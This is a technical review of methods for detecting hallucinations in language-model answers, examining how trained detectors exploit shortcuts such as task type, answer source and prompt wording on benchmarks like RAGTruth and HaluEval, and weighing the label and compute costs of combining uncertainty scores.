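Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. On RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, this rule gets an AUROC of 0.71, and the two versions of ReDeEP get 0.73 and 0.75.

The rule's score follows from the hallucination rates alone. A rule that only says yes or no wins a pair if it flags the hallucinated answer and passes the correct one, and gets half a win if it treats both alike. Its AUROC is therefore (1 + t − f) / 2, where t is the share of hallucinated answers it flags and f is the share of correct answers it flags. At the hallucination rates that annotators found, 100 answers per task would give these counts:

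| Task | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86 | 14 |
| Question answering | 52 | 48 |
| Summaries | 46 | 54 |
| Total | 184 | 116 |

So t is 86/184 = 0.47, f is 14/116 = 0.12, and the AUROC is 0.67. The published 0.71 is higher because the test answers have different rates from the dataset as a whole. Some detectors in the same paper flagged every test answer, so their precision equals the test rates, which were 82%, 35% and 34%. With those rates, the formula gives 0.71.

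Based on the test rates, and assuming the three tasks have equal numbers of test answers, 73% of the pairs behind ReDeEP's pooled score match a hallucinated answer from one task with a correct answer from another.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Task rule | ReDeEP (0.73 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From different tasks | 73% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| From the same task | 27% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All | 100% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

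ReDeEP does well on pairs from different tasks, where the task alone is enough to do well, but only slightly better than guessing on pairs from the same task. The pattern is similar for the other two language models. The rule's AUROC below is calculated from the overall hallucination rates.

| Language model | Hallucination rates | Task rule | ReDeEP, pooled | ReDeEP, within each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
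| Llama 2 7B | 86%, 52%, 46% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.40, 0.64, 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95%, 40%, 31% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67, 0.65, 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88%, 52%, 22% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51, 0.60, 0.56 |

A trained probe can find this shortcut easily. Data-to-text prompts contain records in JSON, a format for structured data, and a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's internal states recognised them without a single ranking error. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regressions to detect hallucinations instead, the pooled AUROC was 0.80, but the figures for single tasks were only 0.69, 0.66 and 0.64. Those lower figures are still above chance, and the task can't explain them, so the probes had learned something else as well. (Each figure comes from the layer that worked best, which probably flatters it a little.)

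RAGTruth reported its results separately for each task. The problem arose when later researchers pooled the tasks, and Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the dataset for it.

### Flagging by writer

A detector trained on RAGTruth answers from different language models could learn a second shortcut, which is to recognise which model wrote each answer. On the question-answering task, annotators found hallucinations in 52% of the answers by Llama 2 7B, 40% by Llama 2 13B, 32% by Llama 2 70B, 8% by GPT-3.5 and 4% by GPT-4. A detector that scored each answer by its model's hallucination rate would reach an AUROC of 0.76 over these five models, without using anything else about the answer.

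Dubanowska and colleagues avoid this problem by testing one writer at a time. HALT is more exposed to it, because its training and test data mix answers by many writers and a single model supplies all the probabilities. A Llama model probably assigns higher probabilities to text by other Llama models than to text by GPT-4, so the probabilities could reveal which model wrote an answer. Scoring each writer's answers separately would show how much of HALT's 0.71 AUROC on RAGTruth depends on the writer.

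Mixing tasks and writers can distort the results of fixed scores too. In the same RAGTruth test by Shapiro and colleagues, the average entropy of the top 20 candidates had an AUROC of 0.37, so more often than not it scored a hallucinated answer lower than one without hallucinations. One possible reason is that data-to-text answers copy many details from a record, which keeps their entropy low, yet contain the most hallucinations. Unlike a fixed score, a trained detector is fitted to the mixture, so it can learn this pattern and appear better at finding hallucinations than it is.

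### Benchmarks with the answer in the prompt

On some benchmarks, a detector can infer the label from the wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, using twelve language models for the most important comparisons and Llama 3.3 70B for the rest. They report that in four of the datasets (HaluEval, the medical set MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely and its answers were labeled afterwards.

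Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the first format teacher-forced, but the problem comes from what the prompt contains, not from running a model over existing text. HALT also uses teacher forcing, but on a single labelled answer.

The text-only control measures how similar the wording of the false answer is to that of the reference answer, with more weight on rare words. It uses nothing from the language model, yet its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It is unclear how the control ranks single answers, because the published formula compares the two answers with each other and so would give both the same score. If the control instead compares each answer with the reference, it uses information that a deployed detector would lack. It would still be a reasonable control here, because a detector that reads these prompts has the reference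 too.

Other evidence supports the main point about HaluEval. ChatGPT wrote its false answers, which may give them a recognisable style, and Quevedo and colleagues had already found that their classifier could judge HaluEval's summaries without the source document. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also reran their detector, DRIFT, on HaluEval questions with answers that the language model wrote freely. DRIFT is a trained probe that uses changes in the model's internal state between layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of that drop may instead be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than deliberately written false answers.

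Two of the methods in *PARALLAX* use only token probabilities. One is a fixed score, the mean log-probability. The other is a logistic regression trained on summary statistics of the log-probabilities, including their mean, minimum, variance and slope over the answer.

| Dataset | Mean log-probability | Trained on log-probability statistics | Text-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
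| MedHallu | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Legal questions | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Training adds 0.38 on HaluEval and nothing on RAGTruth. Nearly all of the HaluEval gain is probably an artefact of the dataset, but that explanation fits the other datasets less well. On the legal questions, most of the labels can be predicted from the text alone, yet the trained classifier barely beats guessing, so an obvious difference in wording doesn't always show up in a few statistics of the probabilities. On MedHallu, the classifier beats the text-only control by 0.16, which may reflect a real sign of error or an artefact that the control misses.

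The RAGTruth row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, and their 80/20 split leaves 100 for testing, about 31 of them hallucinated. At that size, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.12, so the test could easily miss a gain of 6 or 7 points, the size LOS-Net achieved on factual questions. RAGTruth's answers also come from older models, so Llama 3.3 70B was processing text it hadn't generated.

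### How far to trust *PARALLAX*

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper contradicts itself in several places. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call the dataset unsolved for this reason. But their main table shows a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much internal states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method finds hallucinations on RAGTruth.

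They also write that the text-only control is at chance on HaluBench, but their table lists it at 0.77. The table is probably right, because they report that DRIFT scores 0.915 there and beats the control by 0.144, which puts the control at about 0.77. The wording in HaluBench would then also help reveal the labels, although they treat the dataset as clean. The trained log-probability classifier, which scores 0.76 on HaluBench, would be no better than the text-only control.

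Even DRIFT's own results vary from table to table.

| Dataset | Main results | Verification table | Transfer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.80 |

DRIFT was trained and tested on the same dataset in each case, so these figures should agree. The HaluEval artefact is large enough, and has enough outside support, to remain convincing despite these problems. The claim that nothing works on RAGTruth is too weakly supported to accept, especially as Dubanowska and colleagues' single-task probes reached 0.64 to 0.69 there.

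The transfer table covers 30 ways of training DRIFT on one dataset and testing it on another. The AUROC averages 0.50 and ranges from 0.31 to 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer well between datasets of the same format. They cite the best result, from HaluEval to HaluBench, but they classify those two datasets as having different formats. DRIFT scored 0.31 in one direction and 0.52 in the other between RAGTruth and HaluBench, which share a format.

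A detector that fails to transfer hasn't necessarily learned an artefact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* also found that probes failed to generalise across datasets, but concluded that language models may have several separate internal signals of truthfulness instead of one universal signal. A detector could then learn a real sign of one kind of error and still be useless for another. Either way, it fails an operator with new data, but the distinction matters to researchers because a detector that learned a real sign needs more varied training data, whereas one that learned an artefact never detected errors at all.

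### Why does LOS-Net do so well on film reviews?

In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiments, training helped most by far on IMDB, a film-review task with two permitted labels. On Mistral's answers, the best fixed score reached 57, while a network trained on only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks reached 91. The network must have found a pattern in the same probabilities that the mean, minimum and maximum don't capture.

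One possible explanation is that the network learns where the label appears and gives little weight to the other tokens. It could do this because the prompt includes a solved example, so most replies probably have a similar layout. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* provides good evidence for this explanation. Restricting the fixed scores to the exact answer raised the best one from 57 to 87 for Mistral and from 73 to 88 for Llama, without any trained weights. The trained network did only slightly better, at 91 and 89. The comparison isn't exact, because the restricted scores leave out replies in which the software found no valid answer.

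If this is the main cause, the network detects real uncertainty about the label. But it has also learned the layout of the replies to one prompt, which wouldn't help with a biography or a trivia question.

The network may also have learned which label the model gave. Suppose a model is too quick to call reviews negative, and its 100 replies look like this:

| Reply | Number | Probability of the label |
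|---|---|---|
| "positive", correct | 30 | 0.60 |
| "negative", wrong | 20 | 0.70 |
| "negative", correct | 50 | 0.95 |

A fixed score that treats low probability as suspicious gets an AUROC of 0.63, because it ranks the correct "positive" replies as the most suspicious. A rule that flags every "negative" gets 0.69. A network that flags only probabilities around 0.70 gets 1. The network doesn't need the words, because in this example the probability reveals both the label and the model's uncertainty. In practice, the two labels could also differ in number of tokens.

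The label alone can't explain a score of 91 if half of the reviews are positive. Let a be the share of positive reviews that the model labels correctly and b the share of negative ones. For a rule that flags every "negative",

t = (1 − a) / (2 − a − b) and f = b / (a + b).

If b is at least as large as a, then f is at least 0.5 and t is at most 1. If b is smaller than a, then t is below 0.5 and f is at least 0. In both cases t exceeds f by at most 0.5, so the AUROC is at most 0.75. The same limit applies to flagging every "positive". To reach 91, the network would have to combine the label with the model's confidence, as in the example.

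A third candidate is a badly formatted reply. If the model answers "mixed" or starts to discuss the plot, the reply doesn't match either label and counts as wrong. A detector could identify such replies by their unusual length or an improbable first token. They are errors under the benchmark's definition, but few people would call them hallucinations.

A probe on Mistral's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 96 on IMDB. Mistral's errors there are therefore highly predictable from its hidden state before it answers. This could be because Mistral regularly misjudges one kind of review, or because some reviews are harder for it to classify.

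Bar-Shalom and colleagues report no control that separates these explanations. It would help to train the network on the label's token alone, score the "positive" and "negative" replies separately, and remove the replies that don't use a permitted label. The position explanation has the strongest evidence so far, since an untrained score closes most of the gap when it is computed from the right token.

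### True, or true without a "not"?

SAPLMA, the probe whose accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences, is the clearest example of a detector that learned the wrong rule. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that the probe had learned something other than truth, perhaps "true and contains no negation".

The two rules agree on every sentence without a negation:

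| Sentence | True? | True and contains no negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no |

If the training set contains only sentences like the top two, both rules fit it equally well, however large it is. A network that learns the second rule rejects every negated sentence. When half of those sentences are true, it classifies half of them correctly, which matches the result that Dubanowska and colleagues describe.

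Detectors trained without labels can also learn the wrong feature. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's internal states that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, without using labels for which one is true. A direction that tracks truth meets this condition, but so does one that tracks the word "not". Dubanowska and colleagues cite two studies in which the method picked out negated sentences instead of true ones.

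Detectors that use only probabilities could fail in a similar way. Suppose all the wrong answers in a training set are long and have low token probabilities. A rule that detects low probabilities would then fit the labels as well as one that detects errors, and the network will learn whichever is easier. The test set would need short wrong answers with high token probabilities to show which rule the network learned.

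### What HALT's controls rule out

Shapiro and colleagues give the best defence of a trained probability-based detector, HALT. They checked whether it merely measures length, since long answers have more room for both doubt and mistakes. Length alone predicted the labels on their test set with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. HALT could still rely on length if long answers were wrong more often in mathematics and less often in chat, because a network could learn both patterns. But its scores also separated hallucinated from correct answers at every length they examined, so length can't be the main explanation.

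Their second control was the text classifier trained on the same answers. It scored 0.619 on the pooled test answers, compared with 0.670 for HALT's Llama version. The two were nearly equal on chat, at 0.602 and 0.600, but on data-to-text HALT scored 0.729 and the classifier 0.601. These results make it unlikely that HALT only picks up patterns that are easy to read from the words.

However, HALT scored 0.627 with Qwen's probabilities, which is almost a tie. The text classifier also reached 0.710 on question answering without any probabilities, which raises doubts about the data. It may have recognised some false statements as implausible, but it could equally have learned the style of the benchmark's false answers. HALT could have learned some of the same patterns from the probabilities, since unusual wording lowers them.

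Task type is probably a more serious rival explanation than length. On nine of HALT's ten groups of tasks, at least one fixed score seems to have flagged every answer, so the hallucination rate can be calculated from its macro-F1. These rates range from 32% to 80%. If the nine groups were equally large, a rule that used only the task group would have an AUROC of about 0.70, not far below HALT's 0.72. On data-to-text, question answering and summaries alone, the rule would still reach 0.64. These figures are rough because the real groups differ in size, but both are well above the 0.56 for length.

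HALT's results within each group are the best evidence that a trained detector learns more than which task an answer belongs to. A rule that gives every answer in a group the same verdict can't reach a macro-F1 of 0.5. HALT's Llama version exceeds 0.5 in nine of the ten groups, by as much as 0.27, and falls short only on code generation. So it distinguishes answers within a task. It may still be recognising the source of an answer, because a group can contain several datasets and many writers, each with its own hallucination rate.

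### Controls for a convincing study

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple linear probes and with naive classifiers built from features of the training set. A good naive classifier would use all the easily obtained information together: the task, the source dataset, the writer, the length of the answer and, where there are fixed options, the option chosen. Its AUROC would then replace 0.5 as the score a detector has to beat. On pooled RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, that score would have been at least 0.71.

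Researchers should next test a text classifier trained on the same labels, then a version of the detector that receives both words and probabilities. If adding the probabilities doesn't improve on the words, the detector isn't using the language model's uncertainty in any useful way. To treat the fixed scores fairly, researchers should also choose the statistic on the same validation labels, apply it to the same tokens and, if the detector can adapt to each task, set a separate threshold for each task. On the film reviews, choosing the right tokens improved a fixed score by 30 points for Mistral's answers.

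The results should also exclude comparisons that a detector can get right by using a shortcut. The simplest way is to calculate AUROC only over pairs of answers from the same task, dataset and writer. A stricter version would have one model answer each question several times and compare its correct and wrong answers to the same question, so that topic, difficulty and prompt format are identical. This test would leave out many confident errors, because questions that the model always gets wrong have no correct answer to compare with.

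Deliberately changing the text can expose rules a detector has learned that ordinary test sets don't reveal. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest checking that a detector handles negation and other logical rules, for example that "neither A nor B" has the same truth value as "not A and not B". They also suggest having the detector mark the incorrect part of an answer, which RAGTruth's passage-level labels make possible. A detector that had only learned to recognise data-to-text answers would have no basis for identifying the false detail in one of them.

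Trained detectors still need to be tested on a new dataset, with the weights, settings and threshold fixed in advance. For the test to be informative, the suspected shortcut should not work on the new dataset. A detector that relies on the shortcut may also score well on a second benchmark with the same prompt format and labelling method.

Shuffling the test labels can reveal a faulty evaluation, but not a detector that has learned a shortcut. Hussain and Kantarcioglu confirmed that detectors scored about 0.50 on shuffled labels, but these included detectors whose original scores they had classified as artefacts. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature a detector might use, including a shortcut.

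The test set must also be large enough to detect the differences being studied. With 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.025. With 100 of each, the margin is about 0.08. On factual questions, training gains LOS-Net only 6 or 7 points, so a study that divides a few hundred answers among several tasks and writers is too small to show reliably whether any of that gain remains.

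## When is training worth its labels, and can the two approaches be combined?

A small classifier can combine many fixed scores for each answer, which offers a middle option between using one fixed score and training a network like LOS-Net. The classifier learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each score. A logistic regression on 19 scores has only 20 numbers to fit, compared with about a million in LOS-Net.

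Such a combination should have fewer ways to pick up dataset artefacts, but it can't find patterns that its scores don't capture. For example, *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names on TriviaQA questions, although it was about equally accurate on both. A detector that receives the words can learn to discount a high probability on a date. A combination of the mean, minimum and entropy can't do this directly, because none of them shows which tokens are dates.

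### Nineteen scores and four ways to combine them

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested learned combinations on answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The short-answer questions came from two mathematics datasets (BigMath and OpenR1-Math), two factual ones (HotpotQA and SimpleQA) and the reading-comprehension dataset DROP. The tests also covered programming problems from LiveCodeBench and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. With the code counted as one dataset, four models and eight datasets make 32 settings.

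For short answers, the classifier received 19 scores:

- six statistics of the answer's token probabilities, such as the minimum probability and the mean entropy
- seven measures of how well the text of ten more sampled answers agrees with the first, including semantic entropy
- four scores that use both token probabilities and repeated answers
- P(True) and a confidence level that the model states in words

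For code, the main change was checking whether two programs would produce the same outputs, instead of whether two texts mean the same thing. For the paragraphs, the software split each response into claims and measured how well ten other responses supported each one.

Chauhan and colleagues combined scores using logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) and a simple weighted average. They trained on up to 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this for 25 random splits. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings.

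That comparison used the test results to choose both the best single score and the best combination, so both benefit from hindsight. Based on the paper's rounded figures, logistic regression alone won in 25 settings, tied in five and lost in two, with an average lead of just under 0.02.

Logistic regression has a larger lead if an operator must choose a single score in advance. Across the 20 pairs of short-answer dataset and model, it averages 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the best all-round score, which measures how strongly the sampled answers and the original entail each other. Other scores vary even more between settings. On OpenR1-Math, for example, P(True) reached 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.64 with GPT-4o. So the labels seem to be most useful for learning which scores to trust for a given model and task. An operator would need labels to pick the best single score anyway, and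 Chauhan and colleagues point out that the same labels can train the combination.

### Token probabilities alone gain little

The table shows average AUROC over the same 20 pairs when the classifier receives only some of the scores.

| Available scores | Best single score | Best combination | Combination wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only, with repeated answers | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
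| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

(Differences of about 0.01 between rows aren't reliable. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's HotpotQA answers, the best text-only score reached 0.828 and the best of all the scores only 0.818, which shouldn't happen if both rows use the same answers.)

Training a classifier on the six token-probability statistics added less than 0.01 on average. All six summarise the same probabilities, so they probably contain much of the same information. This supports the argument that a combination can't recover information its scores leave out. Moslonka and colleagues found a larger gain from training, but they compared their detector with one fixed score rather than the best of six. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test LOS-Net, so we don't know how much the complete distributions would have added on their datasets.

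### How many labels does it take?

Chauhan and colleagues also plotted AUROC against the number of labels. With short answers, the weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. On OpenR1-Math, logistic regression kept improving up to 400 or 500. The random forest needed 300 to 500 labels but sometimes reached a higher AUROC, such as 0.90 compared with 0.85 on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

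The paragraphs needed more labels than their number suggests. The simpler methods levelled off at 10% to 20% of the data, which is 50 to 100 paragraphs for rivers. Each paragraph contains about 32 claims, so this means labelling roughly 1,600 to 3,200 claims.

The number of wrong answers among the labelled ones matters too. GPT-4o got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, so 100 labelled answers would include only about seven wrong ones, and collecting 100 wrong answers would take about 1,400 labels. The HotpotQA results are also noisier than they look, because all 25 splits reuse the same 70 or so wrong answers.

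In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) combined up to 19 scores using only 100 answers. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
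| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, 100 labels | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree, 100 labels | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Standardising puts all the scores on the same scale by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which doesn't require correctness labels. The plain average matched or beat the best single score on trivia, but on the mathematics problems in GSM8K it did worse, probably because it gave weak scores the same weight as strong ones. The linear model could use the labels to correct this. (The average isn't entirely free of labels, since some of the scores come from trained detectors.)

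Larger detectors tend to need more labels. LARS, Yaldiz and colleagues' detector, is a pretrained text network that takes the question, the answer and the probabilities of the chosen tokens as input. It overtook the best untrained method with about 1,000 labelled questions. LOS-Net was trained on 10,000 answers, but it may not need that many.

### When the questions change

Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations of scores on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, for example training on HotpotQA and testing on SimpleQA. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the new dataset. LOS-Net had a drop more than twice as large when transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

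This is encouraging, but the tests didn't cover moving from mathematics to factual questions or from one language model to another. On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o's answers but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A combination trained on GPT-4o might therefore rely on scores that are barely better than chance for Gemini.

Having few weights is probably not enough to explain the good transfer. Moslonka and colleagues trained their 31-weight detector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. Its average lead over the untrained entropy score fell from 6.9 points to 4.0, or 58% of the original. LOS-Net kept about half of its lead on a new set of trivia questions.

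*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a method that learns to convert token probabilities into confidence values. The method was well calibrated on familiar data, but when it was applied to a different mathematics dataset, its values were less accurate than the raw probabilities. The paper suggests that this happens because the relationship between token probability and agreement among a model's answers varies between datasets. The combinations that Chauhan and colleagues tested may transfer better because most of the combined scores measure agreement directly.

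### Why a good AUROC doesn't provide a threshold

A detector's precision depends on the error rate, which AUROC ignores. GPT-4o was wrong on 7% of the HotpotQA questions and 73% of the SimpleQA questions. A detector that catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones would give these results for 1,000 answers to each:

| | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 730 |
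| Wrong answers flagged | 49 | 511 |
| Correct answers flagged | 186 | 54 |
| Precision | 21% | 90% |

To make half of the flags correct on HotpotQA, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only about 22% of the errors, assuming the scores for wrong and correct answers are normally distributed with equal spread.

If only the error rate changes, an operator can correct the detector's output without retraining. The correction multiplies the odds of an error by the new value of h / (1 − h) divided by the old one, where h is the share of answers that are wrong. Moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA multiplies the odds by 0.028, so a 50% chance of error becomes 2.7%. The operator needs an estimate of the new error rate, which a modest labelled sample can provide.

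The scores themselves often shift too. Bakman and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to set thresholds for catching target shares of hallucinations, from 0% to 100%, then measured the share caught on TriviaQA. The table shows the average gap between the target and the share caught, in percentage points, with a column for each dataset used to set the thresholds.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
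|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| LARS (trained) | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |

A different error rate wouldn't change the share of hallucinations that a threshold catches, so the larger gaps must come mostly from changes in the scores. LARS had the largest gap in the table, but P(True), which has no trained detector weights, also drifted badly. The two simpler scores were steadier, especially on GPT-4o-mini.

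Chauhan and colleagues report that combinations can also produce well-calibrated probabilities. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. GPT-4o's mean token entropy, rescaled to a confidence between 0 and 1, had an error of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.50 on SimpleQA. The best combination's error was at most 0.06 in all 32 settings. They argue that this reduces the need to tune a threshold for each dataset. However, those combinations were calibrated on labels from the same dataset they were tested on, so their probabilities could still be poorly calibrated on data with a different error rate.

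### Which interfaces reveal log-probabilities?

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, developers can request up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though the reply may contain fewer. If the chosen token isn't among the 20 most likely, the API returns −9999 as its log-probability. Software that doesn't check for this value would compute a meaningless average, since a single −9999 in a 100-token answer lowers the mean log-probability by about 100.

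The limit is stricter for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on.

| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | only with reasoning off |
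| GPT-6 Luna | yes | only with reasoning off |

A detector that needs GPT-6 Astra's own probabilities therefore can't work through this interface. Turning reasoning off makes detection possible on the smaller models, but they will probably make more errors on hard questions.

Operators can still compare repeated answers, and the text-only combinations in the study by Chauhan and colleagues did nearly as well as the full ones. Operators can also run an open model over the finished text and use that model's probabilities.

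### Labels or extra generations?

The table compares the main costs for short answers. The label counts are the amounts that worked in the studies above, not known minimums.

| Method | Labels | Extra generations per answer | After a change of language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token-probability score | about 100 for a threshold | 0 | new threshold |
| Semantic entropy | about 100 for a threshold | 10 | new threshold |
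| Combination of all 19 scores | 100 to 500 | about 12 | new labels and weights |
| LOS-Net | 10,000 | 0 | new labels and weights |

Methods based on repeated answers need extra generations and 10 to 55 comparisons of meaning for each question. Computing the claim-based scores that Chauhan and colleagues use for a paragraph takes ten more responses, 21 calls to a second model and ten checks for each distinct claim. A typical paragraph needs at least 320 of these checks.

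Combining all the scores therefore saves labels but not computation. An operator with few questions to check may prefer to pay for repeated answers, while one with millions may find it cheaper to label 10,000 answers once. If a label costs as much as 50 generated answers, the 10,000 labels for LOS-Net cost the same as the extra answers semantic entropy needs for 50,000 questions. This comparison leaves out differences in accuracy and applies only if the language model stays in service that long.

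Commercial models often don't last long. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Operators who trained detectors on those models' answers have until then to recoup the cost of labelling. After that, they will have to test the detectors on a replacement model and probably label new answers.
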